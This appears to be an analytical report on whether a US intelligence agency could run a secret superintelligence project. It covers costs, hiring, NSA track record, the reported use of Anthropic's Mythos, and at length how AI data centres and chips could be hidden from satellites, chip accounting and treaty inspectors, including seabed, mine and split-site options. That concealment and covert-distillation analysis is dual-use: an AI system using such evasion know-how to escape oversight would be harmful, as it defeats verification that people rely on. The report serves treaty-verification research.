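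The agency might not need to find all that power in one place. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that improvements in distributed training could let several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each do a large run together. Twenty such sites, each drawing about 7 MW, would make up the cluster. They would have to exchange a lot of data, which slows training and makes the engineering harder. Whether outsiders would notice the sites is a separate problem.

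The price is more uncertain. Berg and Ho's figure for how much computing a dollar buys implies about $45,000 per H100, including servers and networking, or $4.5 billion for the cluster. They assume that hardware is only 80% of the total cost, which would bring the total to $5.6 billion. Epoch AI's projected cost for Eagle Mountain, which will have newer chips, works out at about $33,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, an agency that bought the newer chips would pay about $3.3 billion for the same computing power.

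The middle figure, $4.5 billion, is about 4% of the $109.0 billion intelligence budget, or 1.4% a year if the agency spreads the cost over three years. The F-117 cost more than that in the 1980s, and the Air Force kept it secret for ten years. The $4.5 billion would be much more conspicuous in the NSA's own accounts, at about 28% of a guessed annual budget of $16 billion. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the proposed budget for all US covert action in fiscal 2013 was about $2.6 billion. The NSA's director could not quietly find $4.5 billion within the agency's budget, but the DNI and the Secretary of Defense together probably could find it across theirs.

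A training run on the scale of early 2025 could fit in a black budget, but it wouldn't produce a superintelligence. Grok 3 was trained at that scale and wasn't one, and the companies have scaled up since. In the same 100 days, Colossus 2 could perform about 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times as much. Building something that size at Eagle Mountain's price would cost an agency about $33 billion, which is 30% of the whole intelligence budget and about twice what the NSA may get in a year. To pay for it, officials would have to cut satellites or human spying, or ask Congress for a great deal of new money.

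An agency could not match the industry's total spending. The $725 billion that the four companies planned for 2026 would pay for US intelligence for more than six years. An agency does not need to match all of it, because it has no customers to serve. But it would need more than the cost of one training run, because developers run many smaller experiments to find out what works and sometimes have to start again. An agency that could afford only the final run would have to get it right the first time. Berg and Ho suggest that smaller test runs are partly why GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model of 2025, took longer and needed far more human effort than expected.

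In 2026, an agency that knew the latest methods could build a better model than Grok 3 with a training run of the same size, but every company with ten times the hardware could also do this.

### How large could a national project be?

Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, asked how much compute the US government could assemble if it treated AI like the atomic bomb or the Moon landings. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US economic output in a year, which would now be about $122 billion. The Apollo programme cost about 0.8%, or $244 billion.

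They then worked out how many chips three years of spending at the higher amount would buy, allowing for costs other than hardware and for chips that get 30% better value each year. A 100-day run on all those chips would use 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. As a check, they extrapolated Nvidia's sales and assumed that the project took over most of the AI chips in the country, which gave 27 million H100-equivalents and about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Overall, they estimate that a national project could complete a 2 × 10^29 FLOP run by the end of 2027, which would be around 500 times the size of Grok 3's and about two years ahead of the trend.

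The cluster would need 7.4 GW, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think this is manageable, because companies already planned to install 8.8 GW of gas-fired generation in 2027 and the president could use the 1950 Defense Production Act to put the government's orders first. Generators for such a site would cost only about $8 billion. They admit that a war over Taiwan might cut off the supply of chips, and that scaling up takes time no matter how much money is spent.

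They leave open how secret the project would be, but its cost could not be hidden in an intelligence budget, because it would be 1.1 to 2.2 times all US intelligence spending. The project would also use 270 times as many chips as the 100,000-chip cluster. Every large AI company would know that the government had taken its hardware, and so would its customers, because they would lose service.

In mid-2025, the estimate's $244 billion a year was an extraordinary amount to spend on AI hardware. A year later, four companies were planning to invest about three times that much, though not all of it in AI. The government is no longer likely to get ahead by outspending the industry, but it could still do so by putting the industry's existing chips under one organisation. Berg and Ho estimate that this would give the largest project four or five times as much compute. It would require legal power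 over companies, which the president and Congress have but the NSA does not.

### The people

A frontier model needs fewer people than a stealth aircraft. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 credits a few hundred, and an agency the size of the NSA has room for that many. It also employs a lot of mathematicians and engineers who already have clearances. But it probably lacks people who have trained a very large model before. Working out why a run on 100,000 chips has started to go wrong in its sixth week takes experience that can't be learned from a textbook, and most of the people who have it work for a handful of companies.

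Pay is the obvious difficulty in hiring. The ordinary federal scale ends just below $200,000 a year. Congress lets the intelligence agencies pay some technical specialists more, but nothing close to what private companies pay. In 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Few people get such offers, but someone who could lead a secret superintelligence project might. An agency can get around the federal scale by hiring a contractor. Lockheed's engineers built the A-12 and the F-117 under such contracts. Some excellent people would also take less money to work on a problem they thought vital to the country, as physicists did at Los Alamos.

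Citizenship may be a bigger obstacle. With rare exceptions, only US citizens can get a security clearance. According to MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker*, 38% of the top AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. Some of the Chinese researchers have since become citizens, but investigators look closely at applicants with close family in a rival state. The Manhattan Project did employ non-citizens. Enrico Fermi was not yet an American citizen when he built the first nuclear reactor for it, and the British team at Los Alamos included Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union. A modern agency that required citizenship could exclude a spy like Fuchs, but it would also exclude many talented scientists.

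Clearances also take time. An investigation for Top Secret access often lasts many months, and the NSA adds a polygraph test. A company can hire the researcher during that wait, and a researcher who waits most of a year before reading about the project will arrive with knowledge that is going out of date.

The government's recent record in hiring technical staff is mixed at best. In May 2025 the *Washington Post* reported plans to cut 1,200 positions at the CIA and thousands more across other intelligence agencies, including the NSA. In December the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal hiring, launched the US Tech Force to recruit about 1,000 engineers, mostly early in their careers, for two years at a time. It offered roughly $150,000 to $200,000 and partnered with well-known technology companies, but recruitment has fallen short of the target. The scheme is mostly for open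 government work, so it is weak evidence about whether the NSA could find 50 brilliant people for a secret project. Those 50 would have to give up more than Tech Force recruits do, because they couldn't tell a later employer what they had done.

### Are the agencies good enough?

People who doubt that the NSA could manage such a project usually bring up Trailblazer. Around 2000, the agency was struggling to adapt to the shift from telephone calls and radio to the internet and mobile phones. Trailblazer was meant to solve this by finding and analysing useful messages in digital traffic. The NSA gave most of the work to contractors, and in 2002 a group led by SAIC won a contract worth $280 million. By 2005 the project was several hundred million dollars over budget and years behind schedule. The NSA abandoned it in 2006, after spending more than $1 billion by most estimates and getting very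 little from it.

A small team inside the NSA had already built a cheaper system, ThinThread, for about $3 million. Its designers said that it could sort the traffic and protect Americans' privacy by encrypting their names. The agency's director, Michael Hayden, chose Trailblazer instead. Supporters of ThinThread complained to the Pentagon's inspector general, whose report criticised how the NSA had run Trailblazer. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, later talked to a *Baltimore Sun* reporter about the waste. Trailblazer therefore also led to leaks, because staff thought their managers were wrong.

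Doubters also argue that the NSA is poorly suited to managing open-ended research. It does well at tasks with an obvious result, such as breaking into a particular model of router, because even a manager with no technical training can see whether the tap works. In open-ended research, a weak team can describe its failures as progress for years, and secrecy removes the outside experts who would notice. This argument is less convincing for AI than for most research, because a manager can give the model a hard exam or some work to do and compare its answers with those of a commercial model. But when the agency's model does worse, the manager still has to find out whether the cause is a bad idea, a software bug or too little compute, and Trailblazer gives little reason to think the NSA would do that well.

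The agencies' defenders can cite a much older record. After the Second World War, the US Navy's codebreakers helped set up Engineering Research Associates, a company in Minnesota. In 1950 it delivered Atlas, one of the first computers that could store its own programs, and then sold a version of it openly. In the late 1950s the NSA started Project Lightning, which gave companies and universities about $25 million over five years for research on much faster circuits. IBM also built Harvest for the agency, which used it from 1962 to 1976 to scan huge amounts of text for codebreaking. Supporters can also cite spy satellites and the A-12 reconnaissance plane, which were at least as difficult for their time as a large training run is now.

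In nearly all these cases an agency set a demanding goal, paid for the work and let a company's engineers do the building. Contracting isn't enough, because Trailblazer failed even though it used contractors. The NSA's staff had a much vaguer idea of what they wanted in 2002 than they'd had with Harvest. A definite target, such as a model that beats a named commercial one at finding software flaws, would suit the agency better than an instruction to build a superintelligence. The NSA may also get better at setting such targets. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* that the agency is planning five new mission centres, including one for AI, and expected to begin the change in October 2026.

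But the old arrangement depended on the NSA being an important customer. In the 1950s few others wanted the fastest possible computer, so companies were glad to take the agency's money and accept its secrecy. Other buyers of AI chips now have far more to spend than the NSA. In the spring of 2026 the agency was still waiting for the hardware it needed to run AI companies' models properly.

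## Whether data centres and chips can be hidden

An agency that could afford 100,000 AI chips would still need a data centre to house them. The chips need about 140 MW of electricity, nearly all of which leaves the building as heat, and many people have to build, supply and run the site. Most research on whether outsiders would notice comes from people who want governments to agree on limits to AI and worry that one will cheat, so they focus on a state hiding a whole data centre from its rivals. It would be easier for a US agency to use a data centre that is already publicly known.

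### What a large site gives away

The cooling plant is the easiest part to spot from above. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that 10,000 H100s would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but the building would need tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers beside it. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a small building with that much cooling would look odd to anyone checking commercial satellite images.

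Infrared pictures of a site's heat can show whether it is running, but not what its chips are computing. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite, takes such pictures by day and night at a resolution of 3.5 metres, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026).

Anyone can see a new substation or power line, but only the utility knows how much electricity it carries, unless a government questions or hacks the utility. Most buildings use much less electricity at night, while an AI data centre draws a high, steady load around the clock. Smelters and paper mills also run around the clock, as do the 137 American cryptocurrency mines that Koopmanschap and Barten mention, some of which can draw up to 500 MW. A site can avoid the utility's records by generating its own power, but its generators and fuel are also visible.

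Data centre construction is conspicuous for a year or more and creates paperwork. Epoch AI finds American data centres by combining satellite images with building permits and other local legal documents, then maps their costs, power and owners, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A military base does not usually need a county building permit, so if an agency built on one, these researchers would have to rely almost entirely on satellite images.

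TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory used with them. These companies know who bought their products, and governments can demand the records, while the public has to rely on company accounts and outside estimates. Other suppliers may be in the rival state. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that key components for such a project come from Chinese manufacturers. A large order could therefore alert Beijing before construction started.

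Builders, electricians and technicians all see part of the site, and a foreign service can recruit one of them. The public may also learn about the site from job adverts and local gossip. A foreign service could detect the sound and vibration of compressors and fans, but it would need sensors close to the building. It would learn little from intercepting the site's internet traffic, because the chips exchange most of their data over a network inside the building.

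### How small a site has to be

Smaller sites are much harder to find. The table takes descriptions of three sizes of site from Koopmanschap and Barten and adds the compute each could provide in 100 days, using the same assumptions as for the 100,000-chip cluster.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling outside | Compute in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for such a small building | 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 1.6 times what GPT-4 took |
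| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | About a sixth of what GPT-4 took |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | About a sixtieth of what GPT-4 took |

Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW. They base this on tests of a program by Joshua Clymer that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW. They acknowledge that this is only one piece of open research and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

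These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. A state trying to hide one could generate its own electricity, disconnect the training network from the internet and dampen the vibrations. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They say the effect of deliberate concealment is very uncertain and needs more research.

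They worry mainly about the future, because better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a dangerous system. As it falls, they expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other parts of enforcing an AI agreement, which are controlling known chips and tracking new ones. A treaty that had to catch 100-chip sites would require a search among millions of ordinary commercial buildings.

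A single site small enough to be fairly safe from satellites would now leave an agency's superintelligence project far behind the companies. The largest such site could repeat the best training run of 2023 in 100 days, but it would need more than three years to match Grok 3.

### Counting the chips

Searchers can also start with the number of chips that manufacturers have made and try to trace them all. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

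Knowing who owns a chip is much easier than knowing where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres covers about three million chips, only 15% of the total. Epoch AI looked only for sites large and visible enough to check from public sources, so the other 85% aren't necessarily hidden, and a broader search would find more of them.

Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the 4.5 million too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They take this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is generous, since it assumes that one organisation has gathered nearly all the missing chips in one place. But Colossus 2, the largest known site, is also estimated to have about a million H100-equivalents, so chip accounting alone can't rule out an equally powerful hidden site.

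In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judged that smugglers were probably getting enough chips into China to seriously undermine US export controls. They were doing so even though the US government had strong reason to stop the trade and the companies involved were supposed to know their customers.

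The upper limit of a million is nearly useless for assessing a secret American project, because an agency doesn't need smuggled chips. If it rents 100,000 chips from Amazon, they count among the 15.7 million with a known owner, because Amazon still owns them.

### The estimates in "AI 2040"

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI, has estimated how many chips a state could hide and what it could do with them. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, recommends that the United States and China jointly slow the development of superintelligence and check each other's data centres. A supplement on covert projects considers the possibility that one side cheats.

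Checks would start with sales records. Under the plan, as described in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), every company that has bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declares its holdings, and within a year inspectors also account for those with about 2,800 or more. The two governments compare these declarations with chip makers' records, inspect each other's sites and search satellite images for anything undeclared. They also offer money and an amnesty to people who report hidden chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about the plan, report that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that owners could declare.

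Published estimates of how much would escape detection differ slightly. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026), a blogger who helped to write the scenario, estimates that 98.5% of existing chips could be traced, with customer records leading to those outside giant data centres. Hamamoto reports that in the main scenario inspectors can't trace about 1% of chip sales, but later find half of those chips with satellites. The supplement estimates that China could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence, if the United States enforced the plan competently and China began diverting chips a year before the deal. The middle estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that somebody finds the project later.

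This is more than anyone is known to have at a single site today. But in the scenario, the deal begins in 2029, and the team expects the world to have about 200 million H100-equivalents by then. A hidden project on the scale of 2026's largest data centre would be quite small by comparison.

A hidden project would also be slow. *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's list of suggestions for further research, gives a best guess that a project with a tenth of the compute would go through an intelligence explosion six times more slowly, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. If the same rule applies to each further factor of ten, a project with a hundredth of the compute would be 36 times slower (range 12 to 64), and would take decades to do what the leaders could do in one year. Copying other people's methods would speed it up. Alexander reports a calculation that the hidden 1.5% would need more than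 ten years to produce a decisive advantage.

The modellers write that many people on their team had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. Their estimate of the slowdown is a best guess from a model, because no one has observed how compute affects the speed of an intelligence explosion. Most of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

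A country cheating on a treaty would also have more time than an American agency would. In *AI 2040*, every declared project has agreed to hold back, so a hidden one that needs ten years might still finish first. A US agency that started a secret project in 2026 would be racing companies that have made no such agreement. With a tenth of the leading company's compute, it would need six years to do what the company could do in one.

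### Under the sea, underground or in a factory

The most unusual hiding place discussed in this literature is the seabed. Operators of underwater data centres seal servers in steel capsules, sink them near the coast and run power and data cables to the shore. The surrounding water carries away the heat. Microsoft kept 864 servers about 36 metres deep off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and less than 1% of them failed, about an eighth of the usual rate on land.

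Teague and colleagues asked whether a state could train a model in undersea capsules using 100,000 H100-equivalents. They estimate that the cluster would need 150 to 200 MW and 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. Microsoft's capsule used 0.24 MW in total. Power and cooling are the easy parts. Existing undersea cables carry far more electricity than the cluster would need.

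Repairs are the main obstacle to hiding a data centre on the seabed. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Many of the fixes are simple, such as unplugging a network part and plugging it back in, but nobody can do them inside a sealed capsule underwater. A state would have to install many spare chips and connections and accept long delays.

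Once the capsules were working, they would be fairly hard to find. To estimate how much the sea would warm, Teague and colleagues divide the heat by the amount of water flowing past. With 200 MW of heat, a cluster 100 metres wide and a layer of mixed water 10 metres deep, a current of 0.17 metres a second is enough to keep the warming below 0.3°C:

200,000,000 ÷ (4,000,000 × 0.3 × 100 × 10) ≈ 0.17

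The 4,000,000 is the number of joules needed to warm a cubic metre of seawater by 1°C. The surface temperature naturally varies by at least 0.3°C, and many coastal currents are faster than 0.17 metres a second. Calm water would be a bad choice because the surface of a lake with almost no current could warm by about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer.

The capsules' transformers would also hum. A floating microphone could pick this up from perhaps 5 to 20 kilometres away, so a foreign navy would usually have to place the microphone inside the coastal state's 22-kilometre territorial sea. But ships, wind farms and pumping stations make a similar noise, so the hum alone wouldn't show that the source was a data centre.

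The construction would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables that this site would need. Satellites can follow these ships and watch the few shipyards that build large pressure-proof hulls. A cover story at sea can work, as it did when the CIA got the *Glomar Explorer* past Soviet observers by claiming it was for seabed mining. But that story covered one ship on one job, while an underwater data centre would need repair ships for as long as it ran.

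Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheating state would do better on land. An old mine would let technicians reach the machines, and the operator could pass off the building work as mining and generate power on site. Satellites couldn't see the chips through the rock, but they could see the generators above and the air vents and cooling outlets needed to release 140 MW of heat. Vibration sensors could detect the underground machinery if someone got them close enough.

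An ordinary industrial building is probably the best of these disguises, because equipment can arrive by truck in normal shipments and workers can come and go without raising suspicion. A closed aluminium smelter would be especially useful, since it may already have a huge grid connection and a history of using power day and night. However, the new cooling plant would still look wrong to an analyst who knew what a smelter needs. Teague and colleagues accept that a running site may be easier to find on land than under the sea, but think the simpler construction makes up for it.

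### Many small sites

Instead of using one large site, an agency could split the 100,000 chips between 20 sites of about 7 MW, as described earlier. Satellites could not reliably find any of these sites, and each would be one of thousands of a similar size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has 10,000 to 30,000 data centres using more than 0.1 MW, but only about 335 to 1,325 using more than 10 MW.

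Spreading the chips out makes each site less suspicious but gives the agency more sites to explain. Each of 20 sites would need a lease or building, a power connection, a team of technicians and fast data links to the others. In a single data centre, the heavy traffic of a training run stays on the internal network. With several sites, much of it would travel on cables between cities, where a telephone company might at least notice how much capacity somebody was renting. An analyst who found one site could follow its suppliers or cables to another.

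Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to be harder with training methods that need less communication between sites. But 20 hidden sites would give the agency only the compute of early 2025, and it would need about 200 such sites to match Colossus 2.

An American agency has offices, bases and contractors all over the country, so it could run 20 small computer sites more easily than most organisations. It could also keep the chips in one place and give the public an ordinary explanation for them.

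### A building that nobody needs to hide

The NSA doesn't hide its data centre in Utah, and Amazon issues press releases about its classified cloud. Outsiders can photograph these places, estimate their power use and, with more difficulty, count the cooling units. But they couldn't learn from this whether the machines inside store intercepted messages, run a chatbot for analysts or train a model that outperforms every human expert, because the same chips can do all three.

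Known sites could already hold a large project. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the 65-megawatt Utah site could run about 46,000 H100s if it did nothing else. With newer chips like those planned for Eagle Mountain, it could run the equivalent of about 74,000. The 1.3 gigawatts that Amazon has announced for its government regions could run between 0.9 and 1.5 million H100-equivalents, at least as many as Colossus 2. Much of that capacity will serve ordinary departments, but nobody would have to hide the construction, because it is already public.

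Researchers have proposed many ways to check what goes on inside a data centre. Inspectors could work on site, tamper-proof cameras could watch the machines, and instruments could measure the power and network traffic of each group of chips. Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared job to see whether it gives the same result. All of these methods need the owner's permission. Hamamoto notes that in one *AI 2040* scenario, the United States and China fail to reach a deal because Washington won't let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. An agency with a secret project would probably be no more willing to let in Epoch AI.

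The huge military complex near Beijing that analysts call Beijing Military City has prompted speculation similar to that about the NSA's basement. A speculative online article, *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, argues that the site is big enough for an enormous AI campus. It reports no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that the Chinese Communist Party would try to hide any. Satellite pictures show a big building but not what it is used for, so people's guesses reflect what they already feared.

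The serious disadvantage of a known site is that a model would be harder to contain there. *America's Superintelligence Project* argues that such a project needs a new data centre with security designed in from the start, because nobody can add it properly later. A commercial site already has its own staff, suppliers and other customers, any of whom might let a spy in. A new site would be more secure, but its construction would attract attention.

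### What would still reach the public

The public would probably know roughly how much computing power the government had, even if not what it was for. A site's power supply limits how many chips it can run, and its water use, which the local water department records, gives another clue. When the *Salt Lake Tribune* asked the city of Bluffdale for the water records of the NSA's Utah data centre, the NSA objected in 2014 that outsiders could use them to work out the centre's computing power. Utah's records committee ordered the city to release them anyway.

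These estimates would work best for a site that one agency owns. In a commercial cloud, outsiders would see only the site's total and would have to guess one secret customer's share. Amazon would know that share, and would also notice if the customer reserved one tightly connected block of 100,000 chips for months, because that looks much more like training than like answering analysts' questions. A few people at the company would then have a fairly good idea of the purpose without anyone telling them.

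Spending also leaves evidence. The secret request for $9 billion of chips reached the *New York Times* in May 2026, and a bigger purchase would be harder to keep quiet, particularly if Nvidia had to delay other customers' orders. Researchers might also notice, as Flerov did in 1942, that well-known colleagues had stopped publishing. Each of these signs could have an innocent explanation, but a very large mismatch between an order and its stated purpose would be stronger evidence. Somebody would probably question a department that claimed to need a million chips to summarise reports.

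Proof of a data centre's purpose would almost certainly have to come from a person, a document or the system's own actions. A foreign intelligence service could look for the first two by recruiting an employee or breaking into the contractor's network, without having to find the building first. Journalists would mostly have to wait for someone to talk. Until then, they could publish a map that correctly located every large data centre in the country, including the secret project's, but misidentified what that one was for.

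## What the agencies are known to do with AI, and how they could obtain a company's system

In 2026 the NSA was using Mythos, an AI model that its maker, Anthropic, considered too dangerous for general release. Mythos is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, which is a large part of the NSA's work. This is the best-documented case of an intelligence agency obtaining a frontier model, though most of the details come from anonymous sources.

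### The NSA and Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 40 organisations early access to its Mythos Preview model, mostly to look for flaws in their own systems. The company named only 12. On 16 April Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) described talks about using the model across the federal government. Three days later Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the NSA was already using it. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) says the agency did not respond and Reuters could not immediately verify the story. British intelligence also had access, through the UK's AI Security Institute, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*.

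The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which had begun cutting off Anthropic in February as a "supply chain risk". The company had refused to let the department use Claude, its main line of models, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security while one of its own agencies relied on them.

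In May unnamed current and former officials said the NSA had kept Mythos because it could also run on the previous generation of chips, while the agencies' chip shortage affected the newest versions of ChatGPT. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, therefore let the NSA keep using it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprinted *New York Times* report. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* says Mythos was supposedly the only short-term fix. Anthropic and the government were finalising a classified contract that would keep the model away from Americans' data. The White House complained about leaks but did not deny the story.

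In early June the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) says the newspaper's sources were two people familiar with the arrangement, who said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* adds that the NSA had first tried Mythos on its own systems and then on Microsoft's. It is unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only adapted the model. Several outlets repeated the story, including The Decoder in *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* and Tom's Hardware in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, but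 they all relied on the *Financial Times*, so they don't confirm it independently.

Then parts of the NSA lost access to the newest version, Mythos 5, because the administration had put export controls on Anthropic and the company pulled back its most advanced models. The dispute with the Pentagon was still going on but did not cause the loss. One of two anonymous sources in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) said that some NSA analysts learned on Friday 19 June that they would lose access. The other said that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements. A US official told a journalist at *The Economist* that the NSA's red teams, who attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, had also lost Mythos, because their permission came through Project Glasswing.

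The evidence that the NSA used Mythos is fairly solid, because Senator Mark Warner said publicly in June that the agency's director had told him about tests of it on classified systems. The reports about the engineers, the offensive work and the contract terms come from unnamed sources.

The press reported the NSA's use of Mythos within 18 days of the start of Project Glasswing, and reported the loss of access less than a week after it happened. A secret superintelligence project might not leak that fast. Many people knew about Mythos, its use is not known to have been part of a special access programme, and officials on both sides of the Pentagon dispute had reasons to talk to reporters. Even so, the reports did not reveal which networks the NSA had attacked with the model, or how well it had worked.

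### What the agency actually holds

The NSA's classified networks never connect to the internet, so Anthropic can't serve them from its ordinary data centres. To run Mythos on those networks, somebody has to copy its weights onto machines inside them, most likely in Amazon's classified cloud. Copying the weights is the first step in adapting a company's model, which is the easiest of the three routes to keep secret. The engineers who customised Mythos for the agency may have done part of the second step.

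But an agency with a copy of a model on its network doesn't necessarily control it. The company can encrypt the weights, keep the keys and forbid further training. The terms of the classified contract are not public. The cut-off in June suggests that at least some analysts and red teams depended on access that Anthropic could end.

The agency could also use distillation, which copies some of a model's ability without access to its weights. It would put millions of questions to the company's model and train its own model on the answers. The new model is usually somewhat weaker than the original. Companies normally forbid distillation, but the company might not notice it if its model ran on an isolated network. The agency would need its own chips for the training, but far fewer than for building a frontier model from scratch.

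### Would an agency with a better model rent one?

It seems odd that the NSA would use Mythos, a model from a company its own department had blacklisted, if it secretly had a better one. How strongly this counts against a secret model depends on how much more likely the reports of that use are if no such model exists.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that an NSA without a better model would have sought out Mythos. A hacking agency would obviously want it, though the Pentagon's blacklist might have stopped the NSA. If the NSA had a better model that all its hackers could use, the chance might be 10%, since it would still want to know what other people's tools could do. The reports are then nine times as likely if there is no such secret model. Someone who started with a 5% suspicion that one existed should lower it to about 0.6%.

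These numbers are only illustrations, and the result changes a lot if ordinary staff might not be allowed to use the secret model:

| If a better secret model exists | Chance that the NSA still uses Mythos | Reports are more likely without a secret model by | A 5% suspicion becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hacker who needs it can use it | 10% | 9 times | 0.6% |
| There is an even chance that they can't | 50% | 1.8 times | 2.8% |
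| They certainly can't | 90% | No difference | 5% |

Compartments are therefore the most serious objection. Only about 3,000 people had clearance for Stellar Wind, and far fewer might be cleared for a secret AI model. The analysts who lost Mythos 5 would have asked for it even if their agency had a better system that they weren't cleared to know about.

But senior officials would also have to value the compartment's secrecy more than the hackers' work. Wiles let the NSA keep using a blacklisted company's model, and the White House approved the $9 billion chip request. People at that level could have known about a secret model and cleared a few dozen hackers to use it. They may have thought the secret too valuable to risk, but the simpler explanation is that they had no better model to offer.

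A secret model might also have been trained for something else, such as codebreaking or AI research, and might not find software flaws as well as Mythos does. Even if the NSA had a better hacking model, it would have reason to study Mythos, because rival states will probably get similar tools and the NSA has to defend American networks against them.

The last objection is that the NSA rents Mythos as a cover for a secret model. It is hard to believe that the agency planned this in advance, because the plan would have needed a public quarrel between the Pentagon and a supplier, several embarrassing leaks and a request to Congress for billions of dollars. It is easier to imagine an agency taking advantage of the rental once it was publicly known. If a secret model let the NSA suddenly break into far more foreign networks, outsiders would now credit Mythos and not look for another explanation.

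Taken together, the reports are probably two or three times as likely if the NSA has no finished secret model that is better at hacking than if it has one. They are much weaker evidence about whether it has a model for another purpose, and almost no evidence about whether a project is still under way, because an agency halfway through building a superintelligence would still want the best tool it could rent.

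### The Pentagon's agreements with other companies

Anthropic's contract with the NSA was to be narrower than the ones the Pentagon wanted. The Pentagon asked AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. On 23 February xAI agreed to similar terms for the use of its model Grok on classified systems. The next day Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to relax its restrictions.

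In May the Pentagon announced agreements with some of the biggest technology companies, increasing the number allowed to work on classified networks. The companies accepted "any lawful use", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the NSA, which needed a separate deal and better chips before it could use OpenAI's models.

White House officials did not think the intelligence agencies needed such broad terms. The law already bars the NSA and the CIA from gathering intelligence inside the United States, so the agencies gave up little by agreeing not to use Mythos on Americans' data. The White House hoped other companies would sign contracts like Anthropic's.

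These agreements set out what the government may do with a model. They don't necessarily let it keep the weights, train the model further or decide what the company builds next, and a superintelligence project would need at least the first two. They do make such a project easier to start, because several companies now have staff with security clearances and experience working on isolated networks, and another contract of this kind would not surprise anyone.

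### The Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is the official best placed to connect the agencies and the companies. On 4 October 2026 Trump named him head of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force. DiMolfetta reports that Clayton will also lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, an unusual job for an intelligence chief.

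His three vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Scott Kupor, who runs federal hiring; and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Hegseth and Wiles are also members, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, and the outside participants include the investor David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. The group reports to Trump and Wiles and will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

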